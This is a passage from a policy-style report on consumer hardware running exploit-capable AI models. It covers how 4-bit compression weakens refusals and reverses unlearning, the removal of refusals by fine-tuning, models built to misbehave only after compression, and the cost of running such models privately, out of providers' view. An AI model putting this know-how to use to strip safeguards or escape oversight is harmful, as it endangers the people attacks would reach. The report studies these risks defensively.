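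His date is almost a year later than the one the densing law gives for 16 GB, partly because his target is harder. He wants a small model to match Fable 5 across a broad set of benchmarks, while the estimate above covers a single skill at the level of an earlier model. He also says that equal performance in real work will probably take 6 to 12 months longer than equal benchmark scores. That would put a true equivalent on a 16 GB laptop between mid-2029 and early 2030.

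Osman expects a model that runs on a single 32 GB RTX 5090 to match GLM-5.2's ability by late 2027, and calls this conservative. This forecast is for a much lower level of hacking ability than the estimate above, since GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. If a 32 GB machine only reaches GLM-5.2's level in late 2027, it would reach Mythos Preview's level later still.

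Osman's forecast had nearly come true by one measure in August 2026, when Qwen3.8 27B scored a point below GLM-5.2 on the general index. Whether it has come true in practice depends on what counts as the same ability, which Osman doesn't define precisely. He also has an interest in local models succeeding, because he runs a company that helps people deploy them. His forecast and Pateder's mostly differ in what they predict, and neither is about hacking ability in particular.

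### What could change the date

A developer could bring the date forward by training a small model specifically for hacking. Most of the small models in the table are general assistants, and a small model could be better at hacking if its training sacrificed other abilities. GLM-5.3 improved at exploits through further training alone, and a developer could now use its outputs to train the small model. Reinforcement learning works well for exploits because a program can check whether an attack worked.

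Faster progress in general would also bring such a model to laptops sooner. Pateder notes that the pace has recently picked up, so his dates could prove too late. He also doesn't account for improvements in laptops, although the memory shortage makes a large improvement unlikely soon. People who can afford more memory will be able to run such a model first in any case, and a few owners of 128 GB machines may have one many months before it fits in 32 GB.

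The date could be later if hard exploits depend on remembered source code. GLM-5.3 often used such code in Irregular's tests, and a small model has less room to store it. Looking the code up would help, but the text would take up cache space, leaving less memory for the weights. Small models are also unreliable on long tasks, which could cause a delay.

The estimate also assumes that companies such as Alibaba will keep publishing their best small models and will not try to leave hacking skills out of them. Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3 barely affected the timing, but if a developer withheld a strong small model altogether, consumers could wait months for a competitor to publish a similar one.

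## What happens to safeguards when a model is compressed and run privately?

If 32 GB machines can eventually run a model that builds hard exploits, that model will have only the safeguards contained in its file. Most of a closed model's safeguards run on the provider's computers, so they would not cover a downloaded model. Trained refusals are stored in the weights and usually survive compression to 4 bits, but people can deliberately remove them. Knowledge that a developer removed after training can return when the model is compressed to 4 bits. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the most durable safeguard, although it is much better suited to biology than to hacking.

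### Safeguards that end at download

The provider of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, block harmful requests and answers with separate filter programs, ban accounts, and change or withdraw the model. None of this works on a copy that runs on someone else's computer. A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, but the user decides whether to run them.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

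### Refusals at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

Developers usually test a model's refusals at full precision, but most people at home run a 4-bit copy that somebody else may have made. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether such copies of six older models, with up to about 7 billion parameters, still refuse harmful requests. The table shows the largest change in either direction for each format. GGUF is the file format that Ollama and similar programs use, while AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to guide how the model's weights are rounded.

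| Format | Nominal bits | Copies tested | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 1.8 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 |

The GGUF copies refused about as often as the original models until they were compressed below 4 bits. The AWQ and GPTQ copies did far worse. By the study's second count of refusals, seven of these 11 copies lost 12 to 68 points, while their text quality held steady or improved. The two worst were copies of Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model in the study.

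AWQ and GPTQ do not usually cause such collapses. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that each method changed Gemma 7B's share of safe answers by less than one percentage point from 93 percent. AWQ lowered Llama 3.1 8B's share from 83 to 81 percent, a drop within the score's standard deviation.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, offers an explanation for these disagreements. Kaya compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies and found changes in both directions. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0 percent of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around refusals) at full precision and 34.8 percent at 4 bits. When its reply had already been started cooperatively, Qwen2.5 3B continued into harmful content in 18.0 percent of cases at full precision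 and 24.2 percent at 4 bits. A language model judged these replies; Kaya's own labels put the increase at 19 points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change.

The Llama copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

Kaya then made copies with the weights changed by as much as 4-bit rounding changes them, but in different patterns. Random patterns raised refusals in some copies and lowered them in others, with an average change near zero. Reversing every rounding error tended to move each model's refusals in the opposite direction from the real rounding. The effect therefore depends on which weights end up slightly too high or too low, and that differs between two 4-bit files of the same model. Adding only half of the real error to Llama's weights cut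 compliance by 5.8 points but barely changed the model's predictions on ordinary text, so a check of text quality can easily miss the effect.

This would explain why AWQ lowered Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate by 23 points in Kadadekar's tests but made no significant difference in Kaya's. The two studies used different AWQ software and different prompts. Neither found a significant loss of refusals in the two formats that matter most at home, the standard Q4_K_M file and 8-bit.

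*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, reported more alarming results, which deserve some caution. It measured how often Llama 2 7B answered harmful requests after compression with AWQ. The rate rose from 0.3 percent for the original model to 10.5 percent at 8 bits, 17.4 at 4 bits, 29.5 at 3 bits and 38.6 at 2 bits. The rise towards 2 bits fits the other evidence, but the jump at 8 bits does not, because 8-bit rounding changes the model so little. Something else in the setup may have raised all four figures. The paper also reports 42.4 percent for AWQ at 4 bits, but that test used unusual sampling settings, under which the uncompressed model already answered 25.1 percent.

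Compression seems to weaken safeguards less in larger models. In *MOMAT* (2026), it raised the success rate of harmful requests by 3 to 4 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and lowered it slightly in a 13-billion-parameter one. That is only one pair of models, but larger models also lose less of their other abilities when compressed. None of these studies tested refusals in a current model of around 30 billion parameters.

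### How much these changes matter

A shift of a few points from rounding matters very little for deliberate misuse, because further training can remove a model's refusals almost completely. This training takes no rare skill and costs a small fraction of what it costs to build the model. OpenAI's researchers used it to remove nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals. Casper and colleagues note that people have already published thousands of open-weight language models trained to drop their safeguards, so someone who wants a model without refusals can download one.

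Many open-weight models also refuse little to begin with. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally declined hacking tasks, mainly those that involved reverse-engineering compiled software, but safeguards barely hindered the tests. Llama 3.2 3B complied with almost half of Kaya's jailbreak prompts before any compression.

Lost refusals matter more for ordinary users, such as a teenager in distress or a company that puts a small model in a customer app. These users didn't set out to remove safeguards, and they rely on whatever behaviour the file has. Compression can also expose them to deliberate attacks. Kaya cites research showing that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once someone compresses it, so testing the original is not enough. Sensible precautions are to use 8 bits where memory allows and to test each 4-bit file against its original.

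Developers can also repair a compressed model's safeguards. Chen and colleagues propose finding the weights that matter most for refusals and adjusting only those. Their method lowered the rate of harmful answers to 1.8 percent at 4 bits and 12.4 percent at 2 bits.

### Refusals in distilled models

A student model does not learn to refuse unless its training text contains refusals. Reasoning distillation mostly uses solutions to mathematics, science and programming problems, which rarely call for a refusal. A developer who wants the student to decline harmful requests therefore has to add examples of refusals.

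Training on harmless text can also weaken a model's existing refusals. In one test, Chen and colleagues both compressed Llama 2 7B and trained it further on ordinary chat data. The resulting model answered 41.7 percent of harmful requests at 8 bits and 42.3 percent at 4 bits. Since halving the bits made almost no difference, the training must have caused most of the weakening. A home user who adapts a small model for a harmless purpose could greatly weaken its refusals without noticing.

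The repair method uses the original model's answers as examples to follow and the compressed model's answers as examples to avoid. This reduced the 42.3 percent to 2.4 percent. The result is indirect evidence that refusals can pass from one model to another when the training data includes them, because the two models are versions of the same one. A developer such as Meta could use the same approach when it distils a large model into a small one, though a developer who copies a closed model without permission has less reason to do so.

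### Removed knowledge can return at 4 bits

A model that refuses to share knowledge still has it. Unlearning is an attempt to remove the knowledge by training a finished model to do badly on the unwanted material while preserving its other abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this often fails when the model is compressed. They tried to remove BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books from 7-billion-parameter models. With unlearning methods that also protect other abilities, the models kept on average 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after rounding their weights to 4 bits. The compression methods AWQ and GPTQ did no better than plain rounding at keeping the knowledge out, but rounding to 8 bits brought back almost none of it.

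This happens because unlearning changes each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Suppose the possible values at 4 bits are 0.05 apart, as in the earlier example of eight weights, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.21 to 0.215. Both numbers round to 0.20, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, the possible values for that group are about 0.003 apart, so the two numbers round to different values. If nearly every change disappears, the compressed model is almost identical to a compressed copy of the original, which still has the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

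Later measurements support this account. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that typical weight changes from unlearning were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest step in a common 4-bit format. A change that small alters the rounded value only if the weight is very close to the boundary between two values. If each change were a thousandth of a step, about one weight in a thousand would cross a boundary. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that more than 99.9 percent of weights have the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning.

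Compression seems to restore less removed knowledge when the material is dangerous than when it is news articles or novels. After Sadhu and colleagues removed biology knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B, compressing the model restored about 5 to 7 points on the multiple-choice biology section of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a partial recovery.

Several groups have looked for a remedy. Zhang and colleagues proposed SURE, which makes larger changes to the weights but only in the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, simulate the rounding during unlearning to make the forgetting survive it. The table shows results for both remedies with one unlearning method on the news articles, with every model at 4 bits.

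| Model at 4 bits | Knowledge of the unwanted articles | Knowledge of the other articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| After ordinary unlearning | 50.1 | 47.7 |
| With SURE | 34.6 | 32.0 |
| With the method by Wang and colleagues | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Never trained on the unwanted articles | 36.0 | 46.5 |

Both remedies make the forgetting last, but they erase about a third of what the model knew about the other articles. (The model that never saw the unwanted articles scores 36.0 because answers that merely resemble the right one still earn credit.) *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) compared seven methods and found none that combined strong forgetting, general usefulness and resistance to 4-bit rounding.

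Two newer methods look better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that rounding lowered two of its four measures of remembered text and raised the others by at most 9.4 points. Sadhu and colleagues concentrate the changes in about 3 percent of the parameters and move each changed weight far enough to reach a new 4-bit value. After compression, their model's score on the biology questions fell by a further 4 points instead of rising, and its general knowledge score stayed within 3 points of the original's. But a method tuned to the steps of one 4-bit format may work less well with another, and the developer can't choose which format people will use. A developer that publishes only a 4-bit file, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, can at least test the removal in the form most people will run.

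### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The last row of the table shows the advantage of leaving the material out of training. Rounding can't restore knowledge that was never in the weights, and the model trained without the unwanted articles kept nearly everything else. But the articles only had to be left out of a late stage of training, because Meta had released the base model before the BBC published them. To keep out a whole subject, a developer has to filter the trillions of tokens that the base model is trained on.

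O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used a list of specialist terms to flag documents that might bear on biological threats, then used a small language model to choose which of those to discard. The slower second check ran on only a fraction of the text, which saved computation. According to Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological threats and showed no measurable loss in unrelated abilities.

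The filtered models also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats and found them more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after training. This makes sense, because a filtered model has to learn the subject, while further training only has to uncover the knowledge hidden in the other models.

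The protection still has limits. A modern small model trains on tens of trillions of tokens, so 300 million more is a tiny addition, and a well-funded group would have enough computing power for it. Finding that much specialist text would be harder. Only one group would need to succeed, though, because it could then publish the result for everyone else.

Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, and they suggest that success depends on the details of the filter. In their reading of the evidence, filtering works for removing a whole field of science or engineering, but not for narrow topics within a field or general tendencies such as rudeness. Filters must also handle many languages, and a mistake may show up only at the end of a long training run, when the only fix is to start again. It is unclear whether larger models, which memorize text after fewer repetitions,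 need stricter filters. A company that distils a small model would also have to filter the teacher's outputs, since a teacher trained on unfiltered data could pass on the knowledge.

The most serious weakness of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous information that appears in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found this with their filtered models, which could use such information when, for instance, a search tool supplied it. Filtering therefore removes what a model can recall but leaves its skill at reading and applying text. It still helps in biology, where beginners often can't use the documents they find, because a filtered model would be less able to tell which documents matter, notice errors in them, or supply the background they leave out. It is unknown how much less useful a filtered model would be to a misuser, because the laboratory trials all used models with the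 knowledge intact.

### Could filtering work for hacking?

Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question, but there are good reasons to expect filtering to be less effective against hacking than against biological threats. Biological threats depend on specialised facts, many of which appear in a fairly separate literature, while exploits depend largely on general skill with software. The FreeBSD flaw in AISLE's tests, for example, was a mistake that every competent programmer should know about. A model that couldn't recognise it would also be unable to help programmers avoid or repair it.

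A developer could still filter out the most specialised training material, such as detailed accounts of how to defeat an operating system's defences. That might slow a model down on hard targets. But reinforcement learning, which Z.ai mainly credits for GLM-5.3's gains, could teach the missing skill without the filtered text. A capable programming model would be a strong starting point for such training, even if hacking texts had been removed from its data.

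Filtering out hacking material would also hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, which needed an open-weight model to analyse the attack on its systems. It could also make a laptop-sized model much worse at ordinary programming, which is a popular use of small models.

### Making further training harder

Some researchers try to protect a model's weights so that nobody can easily remove refusals or add knowledge. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is difficult. One simple trick is to multiply the weights in one layer by a large number and divide those in the layer before it by the same number. This makes training unstable without changing the model's answers, but anyone who looks at the weights can see the imbalance and undo it.

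A developer could instead search for weights that work well but resist training. This is difficult because the search relies on the same kind of training that the weights should resist. The researchers tried a simplified version of this search on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and none of their attempts found such weights, even though they exist.

Their own method, DLR-Lock, relies on a difference between running a model and training it. A computer that runs a model can discard the results of each layer once the next layer has used them. A computer that trains it has to keep them all, in order to work out how to change the weights. DLR-Lock replaces certain large blocks of the model with long chains of thin layers that compute nearly the same thing with about as many parameters. The model then takes roughly as much memory to run as before but far more to train. For the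 simplest attack, the cost of training grows roughly in proportion to

d ÷ r

where d is the width of the model's internal signal and r the width of the thin layers. A model with d = 4,096 and r = 64 would give a ratio of 64, although the real increase also depends on the hardware and on how much of the memory those blocks use.

Sakamoto and colleagues tested the lock on Qwen3 and on their own models, against attackers who knew how it worked, and none of the attacks made training cheap again. The lock raises the cost of all further training, including the harmless kind that is a main reason to publish weights. The added cost is limited, because an attacker can always train an ordinary model on the locked model's outputs instead, then share that unlocked copy. A lock of this kind also doesn't address harmful abilities that the model already has and will use when asked.

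Hardly any of this work covers compression. The attacks in the DLR-Lock paper's summary include freezing some parameters, training small add-on layers and distilling the chains of thin layers back into ordinary blocks, but not rounding the weights. Rounding might damage the locked model itself, because errors could build up along the chains. If so, home users would have a reason to prefer unlocked models.

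In one test of a more resistant kind of unlearning, compression reversed most of the forgetting. Zhang and colleagues used RMU, a method researchers developed for removing hazardous knowledge, to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. They tried it both alone and with additional training that should deepen the forgetting. At full precision, both versions scored zero on questions about the books. At 4 bits they scored 29.3 and 27.4, compared with 36.8 for a compressed model that had never unlearned anything.

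## Does it matter whether a dangerous model fits on a laptop?

Anyone who can spend $20 to $40 an hour can already run a model that needs a server, so whether a model fits on a laptop hardly matters to a well-funded attacker. It matters more to people who have little money or a strong need for secrecy, because a model running on their own computer involves no account to close or payment to trace. Software that reads a model from disk can already run very large open-weight models privately on an ordinary laptop, but far too slowly for most hacking.

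### Renting or buying enough memory

The *GLM 5.2* guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, recommends one server with eight NVIDIA H200 processors for the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and size, so it should run on the same server. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists an H200 at $5.29 an hour, billed by the second with no commitment, so eight cost about $42 an hour.

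The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, with about 320 billion parameters, needs less memory. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3-Flash* describes a 4-bit set-up with four B200 processors, which leaves enough memory to serve many customers at once. A single user could manage with two H200s. In the table, the set-ups with eight H200s and four B200s are published, and the other two are calculated from the size of the weights at 4 bits.

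| Model | Bits per weight | Processors | Memory (GB) | Price per hour | Price per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 8 H200 | 1,128 | $42.32 | $1,016 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 | 4 H200 | 564 | $21.16 | $508 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4 | 4 B200 | 720 | $35.96 | $863 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4 | 2 H200 | 282 | $10.58 | $254 |

A long attack on a simulated company network might require the model to write 5 million tokens. At an assumed 40 tokens per second, this would take the eight H200s 35 hours and cost about $1,470, which a ransomware gang could easily afford. The cost per token falls if the attacker runs several attempts side by side, because they share each pass through the weights. For the $10,149 that a fully configured MacBook Pro cost in July, an attacker could rent the same server for ten days.

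An attacker who wants to avoid rental companies can buy hardware with enough memory instead. The $22,299 Mac Studio has 512 GB, enough for GLM-5.3 at 4 bits. Four linked 128 GB machines have the same total. Each one holds a quarter of the layers and passes its output, a few thousand numbers per token, to the next over a network cable. Linking machines adds memory but not much speed, because every token still has to go through all four in turn.

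Lack of skill is not much of a barrier either, since the vLLM guide gives a single command that starts the model. An attacker who can use an exploit against a hardened target can presumably rent a server and run that command.

### Running a model that is larger than memory

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its experts for each token, so the others can be stored somewhere slower. The mildest version of this, called offloading, keeps the layers that every token uses on the graphics card and puts many of the experts in the computer's main memory. The processor runs those experts, and the card runs the rest of the model.

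Offloading works well when the graphics card and main memory together can hold the model. colibrì, a free program for running large models at home, lists speeds for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters plus a 51-billion-parameter lookup table. With its experts stored in 2 bits, the model generates about 56 tokens per second on a PC with a 24 GB graphics card and 62 GB of main memory, and about 8 without the card. A home user with that PC can therefore run a model several times the size of a consumer-size one at a comfortable speed, though nobody has measured how much ability the 2-bit version has lost on hard tasks.

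Edge0, a company that makes models for personal computers, claims a better result. It reports that in its own tests, Edge0-145B used at most 29 GB of memory on a laptop and wrote more than 80 tokens per second (Edge0, 2026). To save memory, groups of 64 experts share two large matrices, and about 48 GB of vocabulary data stays on disk.

The announcement's peak memory figure of 29 GB seems to conflict with the roughly 40 GB of experts it also puts in system memory. On a MacBook, the graphics processor and the rest of the system share one pool of memory, so 40 GB of experts cannot fit within a 29 GB peak. The 29 GB may leave out experts that are not in use at that moment, in which case the model needs a 64 GB machine. The model's parameter count is also a poor guide to its ability, because experts that share most of their weights can differ less from one another.

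### Streaming a model from disk

When even main memory is too small, software can leave the experts on disk and read each one when the router picks it, as colibrì does with GLM-5.2. Ferreira (2026) reported in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* that a 1.5 TB model was running on 25 GB of memory. The weights take up 1.5 TB at 16 bits, but colibrì reads a 4-bit version that takes up about 380 GB.

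Its developer, as vforno explains in *Show HN*, keeps the 17 billion parameters that every token uses in memory, where they take 9.9 GB at 4 bits. The other 370 GB consists of more than 21,000 experts of about 19 MB each, and these stay on disk. For each token, the model uses 8 experts in each of 75 layers, so the software needs

75 × 8 × 19 MB ≈ 11.4 GB

of experts per token. A disk that delivers 3 GB per second would take 3.8 seconds to read them all. The software saves some of that time by keeping recently used experts in whatever memory is free.

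On the developer's laptop with 25 GB of memory, this gave 0.05 to 0.1 tokens per second. More memory increases the speed a lot. colibrì's own documentation lists 1.83 tokens per second for a desktop with 128 GB, and about 9 for a machine with six RTX 5090 cards that holds every expert in memory.

An independent test, Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri*, measured a lower speed of about 0.3 tokens per second on the same type of 128 GB desktop, with a disk that delivered 3 GB per second. Skipping the experts to which the router gave little weight raised this to 0.42 but somewhat reduced quality. In that run, the disk accounted for 40 percent of the waiting and the arithmetic on the experts for 47 percent, so even an infinitely fast disk would have raised the speed to only about 0.7. Guessing several tokens ahead, which speeds up Muse Glimmer, slowed this model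 because the extra tokens required extra experts. The test was short, and speeds rise somewhat as the software learns which experts to keep.

Other software runs at similar speeds, which suggests that the hardware is the limit. *GLM 5.2 ds4 gguf* reports about 0.4 tokens per second with one such program, on a PC with a 16 GB graphics card and 30 GB of main memory.

The approach also works with GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests. *GLM-5.3 for colibrì (int4-gs64)*, a page by the same developer, offers a 419 GB version that uses about 13.6 GB of memory. The developer has confirmed that this version writes coherent text but has not compared its output token by token with the original's. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, also runs this way, taking up 1.56 TB of disk space and 9.4 seconds per token.

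In a literal sense, a model about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits already runs on a laptop. The estimate of 2027 or later for a 32 GB machine is for a model that runs at a useful speed.

### Which misuse can wait?

A million tokens take about 7 hours at 40 tokens per second and about 116 days at 0.1 tokens per second. The table also gives the times for a short answer of 2,000 tokens and for the 110,000 tokens that Qwen3.8 27B writes for an average test task.

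| Set-up | Tokens per second | 2,000 tokens | 110,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 from disk, 25 GB laptop | 0.1 | 5.6 hours | 13 days | 116 days |
| GLM-5.2 from disk, 128 GB desktop, independent test | 0.42 | 1.3 hours | 3 days | 28 days |
| GLM-5.2 from disk, 128 GB desktop, colibrì's figure | 1.83 | 18 minutes | 17 hours | 6 days |
| GLM-5.2 in memory, six RTX 5090 cards | 9 | 4 minutes | 3.4 hours | 31 hours |
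| Any model that runs at 40 tokens per second | 40 | 50 seconds | 46 minutes | 7 hours |

Sleeping Robots suggests overnight code reviews as a practical use for streaming. At 0.42 tokens per second, an eight-hour night yields about 12,000 tokens, a ninth of what a small reasoning model writes for one typical task. A review that short would have to skip most of the reasoning that makes these models good at finding flaws. Reading is faster than writing because the software can use each expert it loads for many tokens of the prompt. colibrì reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash read a 3,324-token prompt in 90 seconds, or 37 tokens per second, on a machine where it writes only about 1.5 tokens per second.

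The delay hinders hacking most. A long network attack that uses 5 million tokens would take 19 months at 0.1 tokens per second and a month at 1.83. By then the defenders may have changed the passwords or noticed the intruder. An attacker who wants to turn a published security fix into an exploit has to finish before users install the update, and a slow machine would usually take too long. Searching for unknown flaws has no such deadline, but it involves reading and testing large amounts of code, and someone else may find and fix the flaw first. An attacker with a hard target therefore has good reason to pay for a server.

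Someone whose cell cultures take days to grow could accept waiting hours for a model's advice. Participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues sent an average of 23 prompts a day. At 0.1 tokens per second, a laptop writes 8,640 tokens a day, enough for about four short answers. The 128 GB desktop, at 1.83 tokens per second, could answer all 23 prompts with 2,000 tokens each in under eight hours.

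But biology is also where streaming a huge model helps least. The best consumer-size model scores within about 8 points of Kimi K3 on SecureBio's three tests and answers in minutes, so few people would have a reason to wait for a streamed answer. Very large models are far ahead at building exploits, but that work takes too many tokens to run from disk. Streaming therefore adds little to the danger today. That could change if faster disks and better caching let ordinary machines stream these models at 5 or 10 tokens per second, since a long attack would then take about a week.

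### What a private machine hides

People can run a model in several places, and each leaves different traces.

| Where the model runs | Who could read the requests | Records that exist | Who could stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model's own service | The developer | Account, payment, requests | The developer |
| An open-weight model on a hosting service | The host | Account, payment, perhaps requests | The host, until the user switches to another |
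| A rented server | The rental company, if it searches the machine | Account, payment, hours of use | The rental company |
| The user's own computer | Nobody else | Perhaps the download | Nobody, without seizing the computer |

Most of the oversight disappears when a user moves from a closed model's service to a rented server. Developers of closed models look for misuse in what customers write. A rental company sees that someone used eight processors for a day and has no particular reason to look further. The release of the weights makes this move possible, regardless of the model's size.

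Someone who runs a model on their own computer instead of a rented server leaves no account or payment records with a server provider. Such records seldom prevent an attack, but they can help investigators identify the attacker afterwards, and the risk of being identified may deter people who have something to lose. Careful criminals can make the records less useful by using stolen cards or false names. A person acting alone for the first time is more likely to make a mistake, so the lack of records probably helps amateurs more than professionals.

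Far more people would also have access. Many ordinary PCs have 16 GB of memory, and their owners could run a model that fits in it at no extra cost. Very few people want to cause mass harm, but when more people can run a dangerous model, more of those few can too. Someone who would never spend $1,000 on a rented server might well try it on a computer they already own.

Privacy also greatly benefits honest users, including defenders. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) advises companies to set up their own open-weight model before they need one, because closed models may fail to analyse an attack, as they did for Hugging Face in July 2026.

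How much this matters depends largely on the attacker. For a state agency or a professional gang, the release of the weights matters most, and a smaller version a year later changes little. But a model that runs well on a home computer could be the first that a lone person with a grudge can use without anybody noticing.

### Checks that remain

Websites that distribute models can remove a dangerous one, which would stop some casual users, but removal works best in the first hours. Hugging Face already lists 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3 made by other people, and *GLM 5.2 ds4 gguf* is an exact copy of a file that antirez published elsewhere on the same site. Once people have copies on private disks, they can share them by other means.

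A company can notice strange logins, unusual commands or large transfers of data whether the attacker is a person, a rented model or a model running on a laptop. It can also install updates faster and limit what each account can reach. These defences help against every kind of attacker, but only organisations with the staff to run them benefit.

Someone planning a biological attack still needs physical materials. DNA suppliers can screen orders whatever software the customer used, so screening is one of the few checks that works just as well when the attacker runs a model privately. Suppliers can also close gaps in screening without the AI industry's cooperation.

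Cloud companies can verify their customers' identities, compare them with sanctions lists and respond to reports of abuse. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report when those customers train very large models, but neither measure would cover a model run on a home computer. Identity checks could help investigators trace an attack from a rented server. Reports on training would rarely catch misuse, since running a finished model on eight processors looks like the work of any small start-up.

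Export controls have a similar limit. They can reduce a country's supply of advanced chips, which makes it harder to train frontier models there or run millions of copies. But eight processors are much easier to get, including by renting them abroad, and ordinary laptops are on sale almost everywhere. US export rules generally don't cover published weights. China also depends less on American chips than it used to. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3-Flash* reports that the company served that model on a large cluster of Chinese chips, at a cost per token comparable to that of mainstream NVIDIA hardware.

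### Rules based on training compute

Some laws require extra precautions for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its provider must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

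A common estimate of the computation is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, every active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the software works out how to update the weights. For a dense model with 27 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba used for Qwen3, this gives

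6 × 27 × 10^9 × 36 × 10^12 ≈ 5.8 × 10^24

or 58 percent of the threshold. The model would have to train on about 62 trillion tokens to reach 10^25. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning and other training after this main phase, which would raise the total.

Larger models can stay below the threshold too, because the formula counts only active parameters. According to Z.ai, GLM-5.3-Flash has 18 billion active parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.2 × 10^24 operations. If the full GLM-5.3, with 40 billion active parameters, trained on the same amount of text, its main training phase would come to 7.2 × 10^24. GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits, yet it could fall below the threshold unless its later training made up the difference. The threshold misses efficient models in general, and consumer-size models are the most efficient.

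Distilled models may be treated differently. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the computation used to create the original model counts toward the total for distilled and quantized versions. The article describes this rule for a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, which determines whether a model counts as general-purpose. If the Commission applies the same method at 10^25, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from a frontier model would be presumed to pose systemic risk, while an equally capable model trained from scratch would not.

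Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If that figure is unknown, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), anyone who exceeds the limit with a systemic-risk model must meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission.

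Harmful modifications need far less computation than the legal limit, which is a third of 5.8 × 10^24 operations, or 1.9 × 10^24. If an H200 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, reaching that limit would take about 1.35 million processor-hours and cost $7 million at Runpod's price. O'Brien and colleagues used at most 300 million tokens when they tried to restore filtered biology knowledge. Training the 27-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes 4.9 × 10^19 operations, one forty-thousandth of the limit. That is about 34 processor-hours, or $180.

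The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, but only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, even though a given skill remains just as dangerous. A consumer-size model that matches Mythos Preview at exploits in late 2027 would probably be well behind the most advanced models then, so it might not qualify even though it could do what alarmed governments in April 2026.

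The AI Act makes no exception for open-source releases of models with systemic risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand changes, make a provider recall a model from the market, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall can end official downloads and commercial use in the EU, but it can't retrieve copies from private computers, so these powers are most useful before release.

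The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology requires it, and a review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Lowering the threshold to 10^24 operations would cover the 27-billion-parameter example, but also many models that pose no special danger. Tests of what a model can do would better identify the dangerous ones, but they cost more than counting operations and depend on developers testing small models as seriously as large ones.

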